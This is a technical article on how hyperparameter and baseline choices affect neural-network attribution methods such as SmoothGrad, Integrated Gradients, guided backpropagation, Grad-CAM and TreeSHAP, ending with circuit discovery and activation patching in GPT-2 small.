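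The number of copies matters most near the noise width where the slope changes sign. At σ = 0.05, the true average slope is −0.21 and an average over 50 copies has a standard error of about 0.13, so roughly one seed in twenty gives a positive slope. Using more copies would fix this. At σ = 0.059, the true average is zero, so the sign of the estimate depends on the seed however many copies are used.

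### How users choose the width

Smilkov and colleagues express σ as a share of the range between the image's lowest and highest pixel values. On ImageNet photographs, they found that 10% to 20% noise balanced the sharpness of the map against preserving the structure of the original image. They judged the maps by eye because they considered quantitative evaluation an unsolved problem, and they noted that the ideal noise level depends on the input. They saw little change beyond 50 copies, but Bansal and colleagues later measured clear differences between maps made with 50 copies and maps made with 100 to 800.

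*SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* supports smoothing with a demonstration. As a photograph is changed in small steps into a copy with noise of width 0.01, which looks the same to a person, the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuate sharply. This is good evidence that the gradient at one exact input is a poor guide to the gradient right next to it, but weaker evidence for the recommended noise width of 10% to 20%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that noise is ten to twenty times wider than in the demonstration, and the copies look grainy.

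The noisy copies are also further from the photograph than the word "neighbourhood" suggests. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each puts practically every copy at a distance of about 39 from the original (0.1 × √150,528). Widening the noise therefore replaces these copies with more distant ones, and the average no longer includes inputs that an observer could not tell from the photograph.

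Several smaller choices also affect the result, besides the two named settings. *BayesGrad* (2018), which explains networks that take graphs as input, used one fixed σ for all inputs because this was more stable in its experiments than scaling σ to each input's range. *BayesGrad* also averages the gradients' magnitudes, whereas Smilkov and colleagues average the signed gradients. On the rippled line with wide noise, averaging magnitudes gives 1.44 and averaging signed gradients gives 1. Some implementations clip noisy pixels to the valid range. For a pure white pixel and σ = 0.2, clipping lowers the mean of the noisy values from 1 to about 0.92, so the map describes a slightly greyer picture.

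### Fast and slow variation

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2024), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, extend this reasoning from a single ripple to whole networks. They treat the model's output as a sum of waves of different speeds. A fast wave rises and falls many times as a single pixel goes from dark to light. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that fast waves often go together with fine detail in the picture, though the two need not be related.

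Consider one wave, a · sin(ωx), where a is its height and ω its speed. Taking the derivative multiplies the height by ω, so the gradient amplifies fast waves. Averaging over Gaussian noise multiplies it by exp(−ω²σ²/2), which suppresses them. The wave's weight in a SmoothGrad score is therefore

a · ω · exp(−ω²σ²/2)

For waves of equal height, this weight is largest at ω = 1/σ and falls on both sides. This makes it a band-pass filter, which lets through a band of speeds and blocks the rest. The plain gradient has no suppressing factor, so the fastest waves dominate it, which would explain its speckled maps. Changing the noise width σ changes the band, so the user sees a different part of the model's behaviour.

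The sign changes in the toy example also occur in practice. Mehrpanah and colleagues show SmoothGrad maps of ResNet-50 at noise levels of 0, 0.2 and 0.5, and some pixels switch sign between them. A score that goes from negative to positive as σ grows must pass through zero, so at some noise width SmoothGrad will rank that pixel as irrelevant.

Their theorem that *any* perturbation suppresses fast waves is too broad. The proof covers noise with continuous values, such as Gaussian noise. If a method either keeps a pixel at 1 or sets it to 0, a wave that completes a whole number of cycles between 0 and 1 has the same slope at both ends, so averaging the two slopes does not suppress the wave.

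### Squaring the gradients first

A popular variant, SmoothGrad-Squared, squares each gradient before averaging. Mehrpanah and colleagues claim that it too is a band-pass filter, in which wide noise makes the contribution of fast waves vanish. This is wrong. For f(x) = sin(ωx) at x = 0, the mean squared slope is

(ω²/2) · (1 + exp(−2ω²σ²))

The average squared gradient falls from ω² without noise to ω²/2 with wide noise, and never goes below that. The paper's formula would take it to zero, because the derivation wrongly treats a convolution (sliding one function along another and summing the products) as an ordinary product. Squares can't cancel each other out, so averaging them does not remove fast variation.

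They also state that SmoothGrad-Squared can reverse its own ranking of pixels when the noise width changes. The proof depends on the faulty formula, but the conclusion is true. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = 1.5x₁ + x₂ − 0.1 sin(20x₂)

and explain it at (0, 0). The first input scores 1.5² = 2.25 at every width. The second scores 1 without noise and 2.46 at σ = 0.1, and approaches 3 with wide noise. The first input ranks higher without noise, and the second ranks higher at σ = 0.1. Wider noise has promoted the input with the fast ripple, which is the opposite of what their formula predicts.

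Mehrpanah and colleagues observe that squared maps generally look smoother as σ grows. The likely reason is that the squared slope at one exact input is a single draw from widely scattered values, while averaging over many noisy copies of the input gives each pixel a steadier score. Neighbouring pixels then end up with similar scores, even though the fast variation still contributes to them.

### Computing the noise level, or averaging over all of them

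Mehrpanah and colleagues offer two ways to take the choice of σ away from the user, both for squared gradients.

One approach is to compute the noise level by finding the σ at which the filter best matches the model's own mix of high- and low-frequency waves. In the paper's derivation, this is the σ that maximises σ^(5/2) times the squared-gradient score. This approach inherits the error. For a single wave, the score levels off at ω²/2, so the product grows without limit. The product does peak for real networks, probably because their gradients shrink once noise overwhelms the image. The computed σ may therefore reflect how much noise the network can tolerate, rather than which σ recovers the most information about it. Even so, two people can follow the rule and get the same answer.

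The other remedy, SpectralLens, averages the squared-gradient maps over noise widths from 0 to a maximum, with equal weight on each. This replaces the choice of a single width with the choice of a range and a set of weights. In the two-input example, averaging over widths up to 0.1 gives the second input a score of 1.23, below the first input's 2.25. Averaging up to 0.5 raises the second input's score to 2.62, so the ranking still depends on the maximum width.

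Mehrpanah and colleagues use the classifier's uncertainty to set their maximum noise level. Predictions should become less certain as the noise increases, but at some point the uncertainty falls (on ImageNet) or stops rising (on Food101, a set of food photographs). They set the maximum just before that point. They also fade the image as the noise increases, whereas ordinary SmoothGrad adds noise to the full image. Anyone reproducing their maps needs to know both choices.

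They tested the methods on 10,000 ImageNet images with deletion scores, for which lower is better.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, 10% noise | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, 10% noise | 0.157 | 0.209 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, computed noise level | 0.187 | 0.170 |
| SpectralLens | 0.169 | 0.149 |

Both remedies helped on the transformer, where the computed level also raised the insertion score from 0.375 to 0.412. On ResNet-50 both did worse than plain SmoothGrad-Squared by this measure, so the claim that consistency does not reduce performance holds for only one of the two networks. SpectralLens also takes a lot of computation because it needs gradients at many noise levels.

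The benefit of squaring is hard to judge from these tests because Mehrpanah and colleagues ranked pixels by signed scores for the unsquared methods. A pixel with a large negative score ranked last, even if the model depended on it heavily. Ranking by absolute value would have shown whether squaring adds anything beyond dropping the sign.

They also suggest showing how the map depends on σ instead of averaging over noise levels. Their ArgLens display gives, for each pixel, the noise level at which its squared score peaks, and they read a low level as a sign that the pixel acts through fast, fragile variation. This interpretation can fail even for a single wave. The score peaks at zero noise if the input sits where the wave is steepest, but keeps rising as the noise grows if the input sits on a crest of the same wave. Plotting a pixel's score against σ would avoid the problem. Such a check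 is still needed when the prediction is confident, because in 1,000 ImageNet images they found no clear link between the classifier's uncertainty and how much the map changed with the noise level.

Another option is to smooth the network instead of the explanation. Smilkov and colleagues found that training with noisy images gave clearer gradient maps, and that this effect added to SmoothGrad's. The plain gradient of a network trained this way describes the network in use, whereas SmoothGrad describes a smoothed version of it. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that explanation methods lose faithfulness when they smooth their maps by producing surrogate models.

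### Steps, path and baseline in Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients has a baseline instead of a noise width, and the baseline has just as much influence. The earlier toy model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ outputs 6 at the point (2, 3).

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 6 | 0 |

In each row the scores add up to 6, as completeness requires.

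The number of steps affects these scores far less, and how many steps a user needs depends on the baseline and on where in each step the gradient is taken. With baseline (0, 0) and gradients taken at the far end of each step, the scores only approach 3 as the number of steps grows. With baseline (2, 0), a single step gives the exact answer, because the gradient with respect to x₂ stays at 2 along the whole path. For this function, one gradient taken at the midpoint of the path gives the exact answer for all three baselines.

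Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, used 500 steps to explain Inception V4, an image classifier. They suggest judging the gap in the completeness check relative to the size of the output. The check can still miss errors that cancel. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² − x₂² at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the correct scores are 1 and −1. A single step with the gradient evaluated at the input gives 2 and −2. Both scores are twice as large as they should be, but they pass the check because they sum to 0, the difference between f at the input and f at the baseline.

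Even with a fixed baseline, the scores depend on the path from the baseline to the input. Suppose that instead of taking the straight path from (0, 0) to (2, 3), we first raise x₁ to 2 and then x₂ to 3. While x₁ rises, x₂ is 0 and the output stays at 0, so x₁ now scores 0 and x₂ scores 6. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) chooses a path that is meant to reduce noise. The path changes the least important pixels first, and for a photograph of a flower pot this left less noise outside the pot than the straight path did. The paper also mentions a variant whose path runs through blurred versions of the image.

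### What a baseline hides

Integrated Gradients multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ. A pixel that already has the baseline's colour therefore scores zero, regardless of how the model uses it. When Sturmfels and colleagues used a black baseline for a picture of a killer whale, the black parts of the whale scored zero. In their medical example, a patient's blood sugar of 0 gets a score of 0 if the baseline is also 0, although that level would be fatal.

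The blind spot depends on how the input encodes brightness. Let f(x) = 2x for a pixel whose brightness x runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). With baseline 0, a pixel of brightness 0.3 scores 0.6. Now store brightness as z = x − 1 and change the model to 2z + 2, so that every prediction stays the same. The pixel's value becomes −0.7, and with baseline 0 it scores −1.4, because 0 now means white. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) tested image classifiers for this dependence. The maps changed for methods with a zero reference point but not for those that used a black image as the reference. Adding SmoothGrad made no difference, since it inherits the sensitivity of the underlying method. Many image pipelines subtract the average colour before the network receives a picture, so a "zero baseline" may be black or grey, and the baseline colour should be reported with any published map.

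Smilkov and colleagues warn that the multiplier can also turn a sharp edge between black and white in the photograph into an edge in the map, even if the gradients contain none. This may partly explain why some methods return much the same map after the network's weights are randomised. *GANMEX*, a 2021 paper on choosing baselines, attributes this failure to baselines of a single uniform value.

Some users leave the multiplier out. For x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0), the scores then become 1.5 and 1 instead of 3 and 3, so the two inputs no longer tie and their scores no longer add up to the output. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that dropping the multiplier improved the deletion score from 0.204 to 0.182 on ResNet-50 and from 0.239 to 0.210 on the transformer. They remark that multiplying makes maps look better but perform worse.

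### Alternatives to a single colour

Sturmfels and colleagues discuss several baselines that avoid a fixed colour, each representing a different idea of what it means for a pixel to be missing.

| Baseline | How to make it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum distance | move each pixel to the extreme furthest from its value | still contains much of the picture |
| Blurred | blur the picture | little credit for pixels that resemble their neighbours |
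| Uniform noise | give each pixel a random valid value | some pixels match the original by chance |
| Gaussian noise | add noise of width σ to the picture | chance matches, and σ is a new setting |
| Training images | draw real examples | slower to converge |

The maximum-distance baseline guarantees that every pixel differs from its reference by at least half the range, but the reference switches from white to black at mid-grey. A pixel of brightness 0.49 has white as its reference and a pixel of 0.51 has black, so the method compares two pixels that look identical with opposite extremes.

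For the random baselines, the natural step is to draw many and average the results. Erion and colleagues call this expected gradients:

EGᵢ = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′))], with x′ drawn from a distribution D and α drawn evenly between 0 and 1

The user now chooses D instead of x′, along with a number of samples and a seed. Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether this merely postpones the problem, and to a large extent it does. For a linear model with coefficient wᵢ, the formula reduces to wᵢ times the difference between xᵢ and the average baseline, just as SHAP values depend on the background average. If D contains equal numbers of black and white images, mid-grey pixels score zero, as black pixels do with a black baseline. In a non-linear network, the comparisons with darker and lighter baselines need not cancel, so averaging does help there, though it doesn't guarantee that they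 won't.

Gaussian baselines centred on the input are an extreme case. Sturmfels and colleagues describe expected gradients with such baselines as quite similar to SmoothGrad multiplied by the input, and suggest that the connection may explain why SmoothGrad's maps look smooth. The two can differ completely. For f(x) = 2x, SmoothGrad returns 2 at every noise width. Expected gradients returns 0, because the average baseline is the input itself and differences in one direction cancel those in the other. What remains in a non-linear model reflects how the function curves around the input and not how steeply it rises. (Keeping the noisy pixels within the valid range shifts the average baseline a little, so real maps are not exactly zero.)

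Averaging scores over baselines can also hide disagreement between them. For the function x₁x₂ at (2, 3), the baseline (2, 0) gives all the credit to x₂ and the baseline (0, 3) gives it all to x₁, so the average score is 3 for each input. A reader who sees only the average can't distinguish this from a case in which every baseline splits the credit evenly. Reporting the spread of scores across baselines would show the difference.

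### Tests of the baselines

Sturmfels and colleagues compared these baselines on 1,000 correctly classified images. They removed the highest-scoring pixels by blurring them or replacing them with an average value, and recorded how quickly the output for the correct class fell. The training-image and uniform-noise baselines did better than most of the others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring, which suggests that the test favours baselines that represent missing pixels the same way the test does. When they removed a box around the attribution map's centre of mass, all the baselines performed about the same, and only slightly better than random maps.

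They did not conclude which baseline is best, and their design would not have supported such a conclusion. They used 500 samples for every method, although baselines drawn from a distribution need more samples than constant ones to converge. They also described their blur width of 20 and Gaussian noise width of 1 as somewhat arbitrary.

Another experiment used a network trained on handwritten digits in which the brightness of a patch in the top left corner gave away the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9. Removing the patch confirmed that the network relied heavily on it, so part of the correct explanation was known. Expected gradients with training images as baselines highlighted the patch, but the output of a simple edge detector, which ignored the network, looked more sensible to a human eye.

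The same dataset shows a problem with using a black baseline for Integrated Gradients. The patch is black in every image of a 0, so its score must be exactly zero, even though the network uses the patch to determine its answer. Most training images avoid this problem because their patches are brighter.

*Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) finds that expected gradients, which uses real images as baselines, often overstates the importance of irrelevant background. One plausible cause is that backgrounds vary widely between photographs, so the difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ is large across the background. Multiplying by this difference magnifies any slight sensitivity the network has there.

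### Is there a right baseline?

*GANMEX* argues that researchers have studied attribution algorithms extensively but given little attention to the baseline. Some arguments for preferring one baseline to another are better than others.

The most common rule for choosing a baseline is that it should be neutral, meaning that the model predicts essentially nothing for it. The score then describes how the output went from nothing to its present value. This rule excludes some bad choices, such as a baseline that the model confidently assigns to the class in question, but it does not single out one baseline. In the table for x₁x₂, all three baselines have an output of 0, yet each produces different scores.

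Sturmfels and colleagues offer an argument for drawing the reference input from training data. Supervised learning already assumes that inputs come from some distribution, so we can use that distribution to represent a missing value instead of inventing an artificial image. This is a strong argument, since nobody has to choose a colour to represent missing information. But someone still has to choose which training examples to use, and the path from a training image to the input passes through blends of two photographs, which the network never saw in training.

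A third option is to choose the baseline to suit the question being asked. *GANMEX* does this for classifiers, using a generative network to explain why the model predicted one class rather than another specific class. This makes the comparison explicit, and a user can say in advance why it is of interest.

The choice of baseline can change the sign of an Integrated Gradients attribution. For example, a model might score danger as f(x) = (x − 5)², where x is blood sugar in millimoles per litre and 5 is a healthy level. A patient with a level of 3 has a danger score of 4. With a single feature, Integrated Gradients returns f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline. A baseline of 0 gives 4 − 25 = −21, so the patient's low blood sugar appears to reduce the danger. A baseline of 5 gives 4 − 0 = +4, so it appears to increase the danger. The second baseline is the right one for a doctor who asks why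 this patient is worse off than a healthy person. Pixels have no equivalent of a healthy level, so for images it is safer to compute the map with several defensible baselines and rely only on the regions that stand out in all of them.

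## Attribution methods without hyperparameters

Some attribution methods have no hyperparameters for the user to set. Bansal and colleagues call them exact methods and urge researchers to weigh their strengths and weaknesses against those of methods with settings. A method without settings is preferable for some jobs, such as comparing many models with little compute, but the lack of settings is not evidence that its maps are right. The designer has usually made the choices that other methods leave to the user. A map can also stay the same because the method hardly depends on the model.

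### What these methods compute and what they save

Besides the plain gradient, four well-known methods have no hyperparameters. Gradient times input multiplies the derivative with respect to each feature by the feature's value, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. In a linear model, this product is the amount feature i adds to the output compared with setting it to zero, so the method has a built-in baseline of zero.

Guided backpropagation modifies the gradient calculation. Many image networks consist of units that compute a weighted sum s and pass it through a ReLU, which outputs max(0, s). Ordinary backpropagation sends a signal back from the network's output and blocks it at every unit whose output was zero. Guided backpropagation also blocks it at units where the signal itself is negative.

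Grad-CAM, a widely used class activation map, uses the coarse maps A¹, A² and so on from the last convolutional layer, one for each pattern the layer detects. It averages the gradient of the class score over each map to get a weight αₖ, computes ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ), and enlarges the result to the size of the image. TreeSHAP uses the branches of decision tree models to compute exact Shapley values without sampling coalitions.

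None of the five methods needs a random seed, so two people with the same model, input and software get the same scores. An analyst cannot try several settings and publish the most convenient result, and differences between two models' maps cannot be due to different settings.

The gradient-based methods also take little compute. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) notes that they need one forward and one backward pass through the network. SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies of the input needs 50 of each. The paper's proposed search method takes 1,600 steps for each of six mask sizes, or 9,600 in total.

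Researchers could get most of these benefits, apart from the low computation, by agreeing on one configuration of a tunable method. The plain gradient is one such configuration, since it equals SmoothGrad with the noise width fixed at zero.

### What the gradient misses

The function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0. Integrated Gradients with baseline 0 averages the gradient along the path from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1.

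The gradient is correctly 0, because a small change in x would not affect the output, but it doesn't explain where the output of 1 came from. Explaining that requires a starting point, or baseline, which is a hyperparameter. With a baseline of 1.5, Integrated Gradients would also return 0.

Bansal and colleagues also mention sudden jumps in the gradient. In this example, the gradient drops from 1 to 0 between x = 0.99 and x = 1.01, although the output changes by only 0.01.

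Guided backpropagation does worse on this function. At x = 0.5 the slope is 1, but the ReLU enters f with a minus sign, so the gradient reaching the ReLU is −1 and guided backpropagation sets it to 0. The method returns 0 at every value of x, although x is the model's only input.

### The sanity checks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether attribution maps depend on what a model has learned. In their first test, they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and compared the maps before and after. They randomized the layers cumulatively from output to input, and also randomized individual layers separately. The cumulative procedure took 17 stages for Inception v3. They used smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

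In their second test, they scrambled the training labels instead of the weights. They trained a network on the scrambled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, though it did no better than chance on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The four similarity measures were SSIM, the HOG correlation, and the Spearman correlation with and without the signs of the scores. A calibration test compared gradient maps of 50 images against pure noise. The average was within 0.002 of zero for all four measures, so values well above zero indicate real similarity.

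The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights. Guided backpropagation maps did not change on any network or dataset, however many layers the researchers randomised. In one example, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for a network trained to estimate age from bone X-rays and a completely random network of the same design. Scrambling the labels did alter guided backpropagation's maps, but they still highlighted most of the digit and would have looked plausible to an analyst.

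With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. But the correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. This difference arises because both methods multiply by the input, and a photograph multiplied by random numbers still looks like the photograph.

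Guided backpropagation has no hyperparameters, and on these images its maps depended very little on the model. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which does not use a model.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the picture

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that guided backpropagation partly recovers the image, in a way unrelated to the network's decisions. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, prove a more general version of this claim for a network with one hidden layer of random weights.

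A unit in such a network is active only if its weight vector w has a positive dot product with the image x (w · x > 0). The plain gradient adds up the weight vectors of the active units, some with positive and some with negative multipliers, so the sum is mostly noise. Guided backpropagation drops the terms with negative multipliers. The remaining vectors all have a positive component along x, and their components perpendicular to x cancel, so with enough units the sum is approximately proportional to x.

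Zheng and colleagues defend guided backpropagation maps as a display of the input information that the model uses, not as a score for each pixel. But a random network, which has learned nothing, produces nearly the same display. Anyone who reads a map this way needs to compare it with a random network's map, because only the difference between the two can reflect training.

Other rules for changing the backward signal have a related weakness. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, studied eight of them, including a popular version of layer-wise relevance propagation that keeps only positive contributions. In that version, each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose that every layer uses the matrix

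(2/3, 1/3)
(1/3, 2/3)

and that the signal starts as (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". After three layers the signals are about (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52), and more layers bring them closer still. The map then says almost nothing about which class it explains. For one photograph, the maps for a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel were nearly identical.

Of the eight methods, only DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input, remained sensitive to the later layers. It requires the user to choose that reference. Layer-wise relevance propagation can also remain sensitive to them if the user gives negative contributions enough weight, but Sixt and colleagues found that its maps then become rather noisy.

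### Disputes about the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task distorted the result. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a random network's map and a good explanation may both highlight it. They therefore designed tasks in which some of the visible content is irrelevant. In one, each image paired two objects from different groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the object from the first group determined the label. The trained network was about 77% accurate. Its guided backpropagation maps highlighted the relevant object, while a random network's maps highlighted both.

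This shows that guided backpropagation can reflect training, although the evidence is example maps without similarity scores. For an ordinary photograph of one object, the map still looks the same whether or not the network has been trained. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, since the gradient also passes their version.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, make three objections. First, the test rewards noise. Two unrelated noise maps have an SSIM near zero, so a method that returned fresh noise every time would get an ideal score. This objection is correct, so researchers should not use the test to rank methods.

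Their second objection is that randomising only the top layers should leave part of a good explanation intact. If the model is g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers, a pixel that does not affect φ(x) cannot affect the output for any g, so it should score zero before and after randomisation. In networks with skip connections, which copy signals past a layer, even the outputs can stay similar. This objection explains moderate similarity after partial randomisation, but not why guided backpropagation maps hardly changed when every layer was random.

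Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients at predicting which regions lowered the model's output when covered. They covered regions with patches from a blurred copy of the image. Blurring mainly destroys edges and fine detail, which may favour a method that highlights edges. Adding an edge detector to the comparison would show how much of the advantage depends on the model.

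### Choices that remain without settings

A method can lack settings and still depend on choices that its users rarely report.

| Choice | Where it matters | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Output to explain | all five methods | class score, probability, logarithm of the probability |
| Sign | gradient, gradient times input | keep it, or take absolute values |
| Colour channels | gradient methods on images | sum, sum of absolute values, maximum |
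| Layer and enlargement | Grad-CAM | which layer, and how to fill in the pixels |
| Rule for absent features | TreeSHAP | background data, or counts at the branches |

A classifier first computes a score for each class and then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Adebayo and colleagues took the gradient of the class score, Bansal and colleagues used the probability, and Mehrpanah and colleagues used its logarithm. The gradient of a class's score can have the opposite sign to the gradient of its probability. For example, if two classes have scores z₁ = x and z₂ = 3x, raising x raises the score of class 1 but raises the score of class 2 three times as fast, so the probability of class 1, which is 1/(1 + e^(2x)), falls.

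| Explained output | Gradient at x = 0 | Gradient at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of class 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of class 1 | −0.5 | −0.005 |
| Logarithm of that probability | −1 | −2.0 |

The positive gradient shows what increases the evidence for class 1 alone, while the negative gradients show what makes the model prefer class 1 to class 2. For any one image, the gradients of the probability and its logarithm rank the features in the same order because they differ only by a common factor. Their sizes can differ greatly between images, as the last column shows.

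How testers treat signs can decide whether a method passes the sanity checks. Binder and colleagues cite later work in which Integrated Gradients passed once the testers kept the signs. Sixt and colleagues describe summing the absolute values of the channels as the usual practice for colour images. A pixel with gradients of 0.5 for red, −0.5 for green and 0 for blue then scores 1, whereas a plain sum would give 0.

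The choice of layer also has a large effect on Grad-CAM's results. The last convolutional layers of ResNet-50 produce maps of 7 × 7 cells, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, and any finer detail comes from enlarging the map. Zheng and colleagues cite an analysis by Rebuffi and colleagues of why Grad-CAM gives meaningful results only at the final convolutional layer. This is a good reason to use that layer by default, but anyone applying Grad-CAM to a network without one has to choose a different layer.

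TreeSHAP's calculation is exact, but it can still allow more than one attribution for the same output. For example, suppose a tree tests whether x₁ = 1, then whether x₂ = 1, and outputs 1 only if both are true. Its ten training examples are four of (1, 1), four of (0, 0), and one each of (1, 0) and (0, 1). We want to explain the output at (1, 1).

If TreeSHAP fills in absent features from these ten examples, each feature scores 0.3. The other common rule is to follow both branches when a feature is absent and weight them by the number of training examples that went each way. With only x₁ known, the expected output is 0.8, because four of the five examples that reach the second split have x₂ = 1. With only x₂ known it is 0.5, and with neither it is 0.4. This gives scores of 0.45 for x₁ and 0.15 for x₂. A tree that split on x₂ first would make the same predictions, but the two scores would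 be swapped.

Sarpong and Commey write that the rule for handling absent features is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. The TreeSHAP example supports the proposal, because more computation would not settle which scores to use.

### Removing settings by redesign

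Fong and colleagues tried to remove the hyperparameters from Meaningful Perturbation. They argue that the three quantities it balances (the class score, the mask's size and the mask's smoothness) have no common unit, so a particular choice of weights has no clear meaning.

Their replacement fixes the size. For each fraction a of the picture's area, the method searches among smooth masks for the mask mₐ that keeps the class score highest when everything outside it is blurred. It then reports the smallest area that preserves enough of the score:

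a* = min{a : f(x with only mₐ kept sharp) ≥ τ · f(x)}

Fong and colleagues call the result an extremal perturbation and say that the design lets them "remove all tunable hyper-parameters" from the optimisation. A weight λ still enforces the mask's area, starting at 300 and doubling twice during the search. They argue that λ hardly affects the mask once it is large enough. If so, λ only controls how precisely the area is enforced, which a user can check by doubling it again and comparing the masks.

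The result still depends on other choices. Fong and colleagues set τ to 1 and tried areas of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80%, so the method would report 20% even when 11% of the picture was enough. They also chose the strength of the blur, the shape of the smoothing kernel and a starting mask that keeps everything. The user can look for the region that preserves the score, the region whose removal destroys it, or a combination. The claim that no smaller region would be enough also depends on the search having found the best mask of every size, which gradient descent does not guarantee.

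The redesign is still an improvement. Users can state and defend in advance a goal such as finding the smallest region that keeps the full score, which is hard to do for a weight of 0.01 on mask size. Showing the masks for all six areas also lets readers see how the result depends on the area.

Fong and colleagues compared their method with simpler ones on the pointing game, which counts how often the highest point of an attribution map falls inside the object. The table gives the percentage of hits on two labelled photo datasets, PASCAL VOC and COCO.

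| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the centre of the image | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Gradient | 76.3 | 72.3 | 37.7 | 35.0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 75.9 | 77.2 | 39.1 | 42.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |

Grad-CAM beat extremal perturbations in three of the four comparisons using a small fraction of the computation, even though Fong and colleagues had adapted their own method to the data. They combined masks of four sizes, used smaller sizes for COCO because its objects are smaller, and smoothed the result with a filter whose width they also had to choose.

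Comparisons between tunable attribution methods and those without hyperparameters usually favour the tunable method. Suppose ten settings are equally good and their measured scores differ only by independent, normally distributed noise. The best-scoring setting will look, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations better than it is, while a method without hyperparameters is scored only once. A fair test would choose the settings on one set of images, with the same tuning budget for every tunable method, and compare all the methods on another set.

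Even with fair tuning, the pointing game would not test faithfulness. Guided backpropagation beat the gradient in three of the four columns, although its maps barely change when the network's weights are randomized.

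## Circuit discovery in language models

In circuit discovery, researchers look for the components and connections inside a network that carry out one behaviour, whereas attribution methods score the parts of an input. The usual test case is GPT-2 small, an early language model, performing indirect object identification (IOI). After "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary", the name that has appeared only once.

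GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which move information between words, and an MLP, which processes the information at each word separately. A connection runs from the output of one component to the input of a later one. At the usual level of detail, the model has 32,491 connections.

### The pipeline and its settings

The researcher begins with pairs of prompts. The clean prompt shows the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt changes the detail that decides the answer. In the IOI example, replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes "John" the right answer.

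Activation patching then measures how much a single connection matters. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores its activations, runs it on the clean prompt, and finally runs the clean prompt again with the stored activation in place of the connection's own. The score is the change in output between the last two runs:

S(e) = Y(x, with e taken from x′) − Y(x)

Here e is the connection, x the clean prompt, x′ the corrupted prompt and Y the output measure. Y is often the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". Some researchers patch in the opposite direction, restoring a clean activation during a corrupted run. Others replace the activation with its average over many prompts, or with zero.

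Scoring every connection this way takes about 65,000 runs per example. Most researchers therefore use edge attribution patching (EAP), which needs two forward passes and one backward pass to score them all. EAP multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted activations by the gradient of Y at the clean input. Like the plain gradient, this fails where the output has flattened, so EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs, as Integrated Gradients does.

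In this example, the output follows the earlier curve, 1 − e^(−5m), but m is now the activation on one connection. This activation is 1 for the clean prompt and 0 for the corrupted one.

| Method | Estimated fall in output |
|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.993 |
| EAP | 0.034 |
| Average of the gradients at the two ends | 2.517 |
| EAP-IG with many steps | 0.993 |

The researcher then combines each connection's scores from many examples. If one connection scores 1 on each of five examples and another scores 10 on one example and 0 on the other four, the second ranks higher by mean but lower by median. Finally, the researcher keeps either a fixed number of the highest-scoring connections or all connections that score above a cutoff.

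| Step | Precision settings | Defining settings |
|---|---|---|
| Choose inputs | number of examples | phrasing, method of corruption |
| Score connections | number of interpolation steps | output measure, replacement value |
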